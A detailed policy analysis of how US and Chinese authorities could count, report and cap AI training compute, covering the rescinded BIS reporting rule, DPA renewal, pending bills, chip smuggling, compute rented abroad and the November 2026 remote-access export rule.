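The fourth case matters most for a national cap. The company would own 400,000 H100s, several times Epoch's estimate for all of Horinger, and would never have to report them. An order with these thresholds could have supported a cap on the largest runs or clusters, but it would have contributed little to a national count of chips.

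The last case results from the definition of a "covered U.S. person", which includes citizens, permanent residents, any individual in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, along with its foreign branches. Renting chips in Virginia does not make a company incorporated in Singapore or Shenzhen a covered person. A foreign group's Delaware subsidiary would be covered, so much would depend on which part of the group signed the contract. American companies could face the same question abroad, because a subsidiary incorporated in another country is legally separate from a branch.

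The rule defined training broadly, including later stages such as fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a model after its initial training. However, it did not specify whether a developer had to add the stages together. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 5 × 10^25 in later stages, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total, could have treated them as two runs, each below the threshold.

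Timing would have been another weakness, because the amount of advance warning depended on when a company considered its plans firm. If a company decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May, its next notice would not be due until 15 July. On a cluster at the threshold, running at 35 per cent of peak, the run would end on about 3 June, six weeks before the notice. BIS might then not have answers to its questions until mid-August. If the company had planned the run in March, it would have had to report it on 15 April, two weeks before the start.

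The rule itself would have given BIS no independent way to check the reports. BIS could have compared developers' notices with those from owners, and the DPA would have let it inspect a data centre, but it did not propose routine inspections. It also recognised that the reports would be extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store them. A file listing the largest American clusters and how developers protect their models would interest foreign intelligence services, so a government that collects more compute data also has more to protect.

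### Foreign customers of American clouds

A separate part of section 4.2 dealt with foreign developers. The White House told Congress that these provisions imposed record-keeping and reporting duties concerning foreigners who use American cloud services, including to train large AI models. They also covered foreign resellers. Their legal basis was emergency economic powers, under a national emergency over cyberattacks, rather than the DPA.

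In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This would have closed part of the gap in the last row of the table, but it would not have covered American developers.

### The end of the order

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order revoking many of Biden's actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had closed comments on its reporting rule 101 days earlier but had not finalized it. The draft cited the 2023 order as part of its legal authority, so the rescission removed the instruction to write the rule and part of the rule's legal basis. BIS had sent out a mandatory survey within three months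 of the 2023 order, but almost 15 months after the order it still had no permanent system in place.

The cloud proposal was also still a draft. Its identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still revive them, but the duty to report foreign training runs came from Biden's order. The export rule of November 2026 applies only to data centres abroad, which would be an odd gap if Commerce already required similar checks at home.

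BIS presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey, but they are no longer much use for measuring how much compute exists now. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's stock of AI compute has increased about thirtyfold since the survey went out.

### The Defense Production Act in December 2026

The DPA's power to demand information did not depend on Biden's order, so it remained after the order was revoked. The 2012 delegation to Commerce also remains, and BIS already had federal approval for its general programme of industry surveys, which it had planned to use for AI reporting. A president could therefore restart AI reporting with a short instruction, and BIS might be able to send a survey without one.

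But like most of the DPA, the information power lapses unless Congress renews it. It is not among the four exempt provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress has renewed the act's expiring provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but it let them lapse in October and November 2025. In November it extended them to 30 January 2026, and in December to 30 September 2026, according to the CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

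The latest extension appears to be part of a temporary funding law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026. The bill that the House took up on 1 September still had a division for such extensions, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the bill the next day, extending various expiring authorities to 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If the DPA clause stayed in the bill, as seems likely, the power is in force at the beginning of December 2026 but will lapse within days unless it is extended again.

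Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts full-year funding laws, another temporary extension (perhaps into January or March 2027), or a mix of the two, and does not rule out a partial government shutdown. Judging by past renewals, the DPA will probably be renewed, but a short lapse could come at a bad time. The 2025 lapse lasted long enough for a cluster at the BIS threshold to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

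The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the act for longer, to September 2031. The vote suggests little opposition to the act, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

The same bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. The current fine is trivial for a company with a large cluster. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, so the current maximum is less than a third of the cost of one chip, and the proposed maximum is about the cost of three. Wilful refusal can also bring up to a year in prison, which is probably a stronger deterrent for the executives who sign the answers.

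### Legal limits on what officials can ask

Some lawyers doubt that the DPA ever allowed AI reporting on this scale. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that important parts of Biden's order exceeded the president's authority. It says earlier administrations used the act for tangible supply and production crises, and that the act defines national defence too narrowly to support regulation of AI.

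In its proposed rule, BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that the government needs to know how many American companies have the hardware to build advanced models. Because the Defense Production Act explicitly mentions industry studies, this is a reasonable argument for asking how many chips a company has and where they are. It is a weaker argument for requiring continuous reports on safety tests, which resemble product regulation more than a study of industrial capacity.

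A compute cap would make the legal case for requiring reports harder. BIS justified its questions as a way to help the defence industry get AI. If officials used the same power to restrict AI development, a company could argue that the request was unrelated to administering the DPA. A president could reply that he needs to know about dangerous systems for homeland security, which the act includes in its definition of national defence. No court appears to have decided the question for AI compute.

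Courts can act quickly when they think an agency has skipped a required step. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued in Texas, a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey within weeks, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was about federal paperwork rules, not whether the government could ever collect this information. Those rules also protect anyone who ignores a survey that lacks a valid approval number, so BIS's existing approval matters.

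Other agencies have powers that do not expire. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports on their business, and in January 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI partnerships. The power would suit a study of who rents compute from whom better than regular reporting on training runs.

### Federal orders and bills since the revocation

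Trump's own order on advanced AI, signed in June 2026, differs from Biden's by providing for voluntary early government access to some frontier models and explicitly prohibiting licensing or approval requirements. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to gain visibility without a formal approval process, and reports that an earlier outline would have given the government a longer, 90-day window to assess models. Even with that window, officials would have been assessing models that developers had already trained.

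Congress has considered many reporting bills, but most are about safety. The leading example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI developers. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it to expand incident reports and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A June House bill would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, also from June, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A September Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure by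 certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it builds on a June framework that covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to publish safety plans and report major incidents to Commerce. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent serious risk, and Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. None of these duties, as the law firm describes them, involves reporting chips or operations, although Commerce would need some measure of size to know which developers the law covered.

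The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures could reveal part of what companies use their research compute for, but would not by themselves give officials the size of any run.

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would contribute more to a register of sites than any other bill. It would require operators of AI facilities above 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts is enough for about 33,000 H100s, so the bill would reach much smaller sites than the BIS proposal. It would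 also cover inference and connected groups of facilities. Most reports would be public, so researchers could compare them with satellite estimates.

The reporting requirement would still be a poor tool for enforcing a cap. Operators would report once a year on environmental effects, not chip types or training runs. The agency would first ask a late operator to correct the problem and could impose a penalty only if the report was still missing six months after its due date. By then, a year and a half would have passed since the operator's previous report, and at current growth rates the world's compute would have increased about sixfold.

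None of these bills is law. Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on data centres and frontier models, with some Republican support, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

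### State laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the BIS proposal, it explicitly counts later fine-tuning and other major modifications towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

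The law requires these companies to know roughly how many operations they have used, but not to report the number. When a company publishes a framework to comply, it usefully discloses that it has crossed 10^26 operations, but not how far past that threshold it has gone. Dean and Larsen propose adding summaries of compute use to these frameworks, which suggests that the law does not already require them.

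New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with incidents reported to the state within 72 hours. It is also mainly meant to document safety, not compute, so state officials could learn a good deal about how a company assesses its models without learning where it trained them or on how many chips.

Washington may also weaken the state laws before it replaces them. In its December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House told the Commerce Department to identify onerous state AI laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. The Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure and incidents, whereas Trahan's revised bill would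 override only state laws weaker than the federal one. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal lawsuits could delay one, and a federal statute could replace it.

### A power that a president can revoke

Critics of relying on executive power argue that a president can revoke by signature anything a predecessor revived that way. Their best evidence is the reporting order, which Trump ended in a day, without a vote or a court case. His decision removed the only federal requirement that companies report their clusters. A developer planning a two-year build-up of compute would have good reason to doubt that another such order would last as long as the project.

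The argument is strongest against a cap. To enforce a limit for years, officials would need regular reports, staff who understand them, companies that expect the rules to stay, and reason to believe that Congress will keep renewing the DPA. A company could comply slowly, contest the government's authority in court and wait for an election.

BIS could probably send a new survey for a one-time count within about three months, as it did in 2024, and require answers in another 30 days. Washington would then have a list of the largest owners' clusters, and potentially the chips in each, in around four months. Officials would have to move faster to keep up with sites like Abilene, but Commerce now has a previous survey to copy. A later president could end the reporting, but that would not require BIS to destroy the information it had already collected.

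Unlike the 2024 survey, the most useful survey would go to chip sellers and cloud owners as well as model developers, specify a number format, and ask for all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of the largest few. BIS could check the answers against one another and inspect a few sites under the same law. It would need to expect a legal challenge and ask mainly about hardware, where its authority is clearest.

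A statute would be a firmer basis for regular reporting because a later president could not revoke it alone, though he could enforce it weakly. Until January 2029, passing one would require Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

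## Chips outside the official record in both countries

A new BIS survey would cover the chips that companies have on their books. Any such list would miss some chips and place others in the wrong country. Smugglers have moved many chips into China since 2024, Chinese companies rent even more in other countries, and American companies run data centres abroad. These gaps are much larger for China as a share of its total compute. In ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, smuggled and rented chips made up just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies. Beijing may still know about a smuggled chip if it is in a registered data centre, but China's energy reviews and MIIT's monitoring do not cover chips rented abroad.

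### Smuggled chips in China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or ended up in China. About half of these come from a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch lowered the total to allow for false allegations and raised it for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter are detected. This gave 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of vendors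 in China's grey market by their likely sales, and gave 700,000. Epoch blended the two, with more weight on the first. The detection rate is the biggest unknown, because Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added 312,000 for 2025, bringing the total to 452,000 H100-equivalents. It counted each CNAS chip as a full H100-equivalent, although about a third were older A100s. Epoch's conversion reduces the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents. Agreement among the three is weak evidence because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number and Epoch borrowed the CNAS model of the grey market.

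Chinese customs may have a record of some of these chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the difference could come from ordinary servers or from how the two countries classify goods. But if Epoch's interpretation is right, importers declared a substantial share of the smuggled hardware when it entered China. Beijing would then have a record of its arrival, though a customs entry for a server might not identify the chips inside.

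### Computing power rented abroad

Estimates of rented compute are even less certain. In April, ChinaTalk put the total at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known clusters that Chinese companies used abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, estimated the rest from tenders and press reports, and applied a multiplier to account for unidentified clusters.

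In November, ChinaTalk used a new model to estimate the rented amount at about 1.2 million. That is roughly a fifth of China's compute and a third of what Chinese companies can use to train frontier models, which requires large clusters. In April, the estimated share of total compute was more than a third. The rented amount rose between the two estimates, so the share fell because the estimate of everything else was much higher. The November numbers imply a total of about 6 million, well above the Institute for Progress's October figure of 4.6 million. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

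Epoch tracks overseas data centres that probably have Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the compute in these data centres. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. Johor and Batam together added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Outsiders can therefore find the buildings, but they mostly have to infer who the tenants are.

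Chinese companies went abroad to get better chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their most advanced models in South-East Asia, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained in China, partly because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American bans. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Beijing's block on H200 imports also leaves companies looking elsewhere for the best chips. Beijing's support for domestic chipmakers therefore pushes some Chinese compute abroad, where Beijing can't see it.

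### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. That month Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably to train its models. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) gives this account, relaying CNBC's reporting. News accounts of the post mention no documents or measurements that support his claim.

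Moonshot did not comment at the time. When CNBC reported in November that the company had also tried to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese embassy in Britain had answered its questions. No detailed Chinese rebuttal seems to have followed, but that is poor evidence either way, because a company has little to gain from discussing its chip supply when an admission could lead to losing it.

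A week after the post, The Information gave a different account, which Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises. The Information's sources said Moonshot had used Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, and pooled them from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough. Moonshot's engineers then improved the network between the data centres.

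Both accounts could be true, since Chinese cloud providers also operate abroad and a developer can train different stages of a model in different places. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, gives some independent support to the claim about chips. According to ChinaTalk, it suggests that six leading models from four Chinese labs show signs of training on Blackwell hardware. Even if he is right, this would not establish which country the chips were in.

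Beijing's visibility depends heavily on where Moonshot trained K3. If the cluster was in Thailand, Chinese officials would have no energy file or meter reading for it. If Moonshot pooled chips inside China, officials would have energy files for the buildings, but no provider would know the size of the whole run. If The Information's account is right, the pooling that Fang Lei of Jiuzhang predicted has already happened for one of China's largest models.

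### What Beijing would learn, and why it may not ask

Beijing would depend mainly on Moonshot for information about a training run in Thailand, because the CAC's filing guide does not ask where a run took place or how large it was. The Financial Times reported that Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad mean companies have to adapt models for local customers inside China. Officials could therefore monitor these later, usually smaller stages of training, but would rely on the developer for information about the rest.

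Officials could ask Moonshot for the contract and the bills, and its managers would find it hard to refuse because the company depends on the Chinese state's goodwill. But officials would have difficulty checking the answer, since the data-centre operator in Thailand would have no Chinese licence to lose. They can more easily find out about sites that companies build themselves, because China requires companies to register investments abroad. That should leave a record of a data centre that ByteDance owns in Malaysia, but a contract to rent servers probably would not count as an investment.

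Beijing has more reason to avoid asking about smuggled chips. Selling export-controlled chips within China is not illegal, as Epoch notes, so officials who find them may have no offence to pursue. A written record would also carry risks. Journalists learned of the planned H100 and H200 clusters in Xinjiang and Qinghai from investment documents and tenders. A national list of restricted chips and their owners would be far more useful to American prosecutors, and Chinese companies on it could lose access to foreign suppliers.

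Beijing's preference for domestic chips also gives ministries a reason not to ask about smuggled ones. If a ministry officially learned that a leading Chinese developer had a large cluster of smuggled Blackwells, it would have to either tolerate an open breach of purchasing policy or take compute away from that developer.

This argument rests on incentives, and no Chinese official is known to have described such a policy. Officials did question companies about the H20, but those purchases were legal, so the case doesn't show how officials would treat smuggled chips. Someone in the state may also know about chips that the government has no record of. Nvidia's restricted B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. China Telecom is state-owned, so one of its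 managers could probably have told officials about those chips if asked.

A national cap on compute would force Beijing to ask owners about smuggled chips. If those chips are a third of the compute in the country, officials could not claim a full count without them. They could promise owners an amnesty, but they could not guarantee that Washington would never obtain the list, so owners would still have a reason to hide their chips.

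### American chips in the wrong column

Smuggling matters less to an American count than to a Chinese one. Even if all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were still recorded as being in the United States, the American total would be only about 5 per cent too high. The real error is smaller, because some of the smuggled chips were sold to foreign companies and were never in the American count.

The cases still expose a weakness in sales records, which show who bought the chips but not where they ended up. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to reporting that Epoch cites. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, but it shows that sales records can be badly wrong about a customer's stock. Officials also seem to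 know about some cases long before the public does. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to one suspicious buyer well before the indictment became public.

American data centres abroad are a bigger gap. An American cloud company can put its chips in Johor or Batam, where customs data would count them towards Malaysia's or Indonesia's compute even though they could still serve customers in the United States. A cap on compute in the United States would miss these chips. Covering them would require a cap on compute used by American companies, but Washington has no general register of what those companies run overseas.

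The official US record also does not show how much compute foreign companies rent inside the country. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by American chip designers from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. This is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented worldwide, not an estimate of what they use or of what is in the United States. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers could have produced a better figure.

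### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The BIS rule on compute that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency is still collecting comments. It formally caps the computing power that a data centre may provide to companies headquartered in China without a licence at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The same limit applies to companies from Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

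TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the result is almost the same. The unit therefore avoids the ambiguity over number formats that affects both China's exaflop totals and the threshold BIS proposed in 2024 for reporting domestic clusters.

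The trigger is a cluster of just 760 H100s, which needs about 1.1 megawatts and would take more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The 2024 proposal's threshold for American clusters was 66 to 133 times higher, depending on the number format.

Owners cannot avoid the trigger by splitting a cluster between connected sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the threshold covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share work. How the threshold applies to several Chinese customers at one site is less clear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a combined total for all covered companies, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track each customer group.

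A company that ships chips to a foreign data centre must obtain and keep information about the centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rules also cover non-Chinese customers that train models for Chinese companies. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies years after its chips arrived needs authorisation at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

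Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence to ship chips to a data centre whose main user is a Chinese company, though National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly say so. BIS is encouraging violators to report themselves, which could give it names and quantities for past rentals. Katten advises clients to talk to a lawyer first, so many may decide not to report.

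The rule adds a second set of records for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A national register would need most of the same details about new chips.

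None of this seems to apply to data centres on American soil, although some lawyers' summaries describe the control as worldwide. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A sale from Nvidia to a cloud provider in Virginia is none of these, even if the provider then rents the chips to a company in Shenzhen. WilmerHale describes the requirement as covering hardware sent "to any foreign country", and BIS (2026) describes the target as data centres "in third countries".

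The table compares what BIS would receive under the rule for the same 5,000 H100s in four situations.

| Who uses 5,000 H100s, and where | What BIS receives |
|---|---|
| Chinese developer renting in Johor | A licence application from the supplier or data centre, backed by customer checks |
| American company installing new chips in its own data centre in Johor | A monthly report from the supplier with the type and number of chips |
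| Chinese developer renting in Virginia | Nothing under this rule |
| American developer in Texas | Nothing under this rule |

ByteDance and Alibaba applied to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure that ChinaTalk describes. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, but it had learned the type, number and destination of chips that would have roughly doubled China's rented compute. No American company has to give BIS the same information about chips it plans to install in Texas.

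Washington may therefore come to know more about Chinese companies' compute in third countries than about most clusters at home. But a licence application shows how much compute a customer can use, not necessarily what the customer trains or how many operations each run takes. The rule could also drive the compute elsewhere. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese labs will start renting heavily in Virginia, where Washington would have legal authority over the cloud provider but would receive no routine reports. If the labs moved to Chinese chips in Inner Mongolia, Washington would lose the customer checks and Beijing would gain the energy files.

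### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia has the most Chinese-rented compute that outsiders can find, and its government admits it has little information about it. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs they import. He said 55 of 117 approved projects were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

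Johari later clarified that the duty would cover only GPUs under American export controls, so operators would not have to declare chips such as Huawei's. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research told the newspaper that this was understandable, since operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators rent out only space, power and cooling, and may know little about who uses the chips. The bill is due in Parliament in 2027, so the register will not be ready for the American deadline in February.

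Even this limited register would go further than either Washington or Beijing has gone at home, but its weak point is verification. Tom's Hardware argued that nobody can work out the number of accelerators in a building from its power use alone, and that the minister had not said whether operators would report models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites.

The government has also responded hesitantly to one suspected case. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre. Johari first said he had no plans to investigate, and Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported his plan for the new law the same day. He has since said agencies are verifying the matter.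 Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export controls "extremely seriously".

### Doubts about enforcement

BIS may not enforce its own rule vigorously, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS acknowledged in its announcement. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS would still have to process the licences and expects about a hundred more applications a year.

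Politics around Nvidia add to the doubt. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down amid an unresolved scandal over chip diversion and alleged espionage. A week after the rule came out, President Trump successfully pressed the board to reinstate him, according to ChinaTalk, which now considers it uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Nvidia had set a much looser limit of its own that month, telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Under that guidance, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could still give Chinese companies 49,000 of them, more than 60 times the number that triggers a licence.

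Data centres also need no licence for compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, and this exemption could let a lot of compute through. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS would have to decide whether that customer uses its chips only to rank videos or also to train models, and the same chips can do both. The exemption does less damage to visibility, because a supplier that relies on it must report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made.

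The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not voted on it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the rule. A foreign operator that could lose its largest customer would have a strong reason to challenge that authority in court.

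## Which government could declare a compute cap, enforce it and be believed

Declaring a compute cap, enforcing it and convincing outsiders that it is being enforced are separate tasks, and a government may be good at one and bad at another. A US president could sign a cap quickly, only for a court to block it within a month. Beijing could close every unapproved cluster it knew about and still fail to convince Washington that the Chinese military wasn't running another one.

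### China's powers to limit compute

Neither country has a law that caps AI compute. Beijing could impose a cap in fewer steps, because the party leadership can decide on it and ministries can carry it out by notice, without a vote in the legislature. Chinese companies are also used to AI rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations over four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. Those rules don't limit the number of operations used in training, so a cap would need a new rule.

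Beijing would most likely declare a cap through a joint notice from the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC, or through a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet. The NDRC also keeps a national catalogue of industries that the state encourages, restricts or intends to eliminate. Investors may not start new projects in industries marked for elimination, and banks and power suppliers have to withdraw their support. The catalogue is better suited to regulating types of factory than single training runs, so it would be more useful for a national cap than for a limit on individual runs.

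MIIT could also make compliance a condition of data-centre and cloud licences. A provider that hosted a prohibited run would then risk its whole business, so it would have good reason to watch its customers. The condition would not affect a developer that trains only on its own machines.

Beijing can also use electricity, a broader tool, because state-owned companies run the grid and officials can raise a site's tariff or disconnect it. But disconnecting a cloud data centre stops every customer's work, so disconnection works best against a site with one user.

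The party can also discipline its own officials, which matters because local officials do most of the inspecting and may prefer to overlook a breach by one of their city's largest taxpayers.

Fines are the weak part of Beijing's enforcement powers. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry's own rules can authorize only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, so a heavy fine would need a State Council regulation or a statute. A company can sue over a particular penalty, and the court may examine the lower-level notice behind it. But the court cannot strike down a State Council regulation, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

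### American powers to limit compute

In the United States, a statute would be the firmest basis for a compute cap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and the House and Senate versions are still in committee. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers could not train or modify systems that use at least 10^25 operations until the department had a full staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After that, companies would need authorisation to develop such models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet,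 and that people who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

Without a statute, a president would have to stretch older laws. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of those laws for the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that they could not support a full licensing system, though some could support parts of one.

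The most relevant power is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. In theory, Commerce could allocate chips only to companies that met its conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier training. Bullock and colleagues say this would be a more aggressive use of the power than any before, and think it unlikely. No administration has used the allocation authority since the end of the Cold War, and *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's CSET, suggests that the authority may be better suited to an emergency.

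Critics of the 2023 reporting order argued that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this objection to safety reports unconvincing, but it has more force against a cap, which restricts production outright. Similar powers have been used to restrict production before, though. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines to free workers and equipment for other metals, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation.

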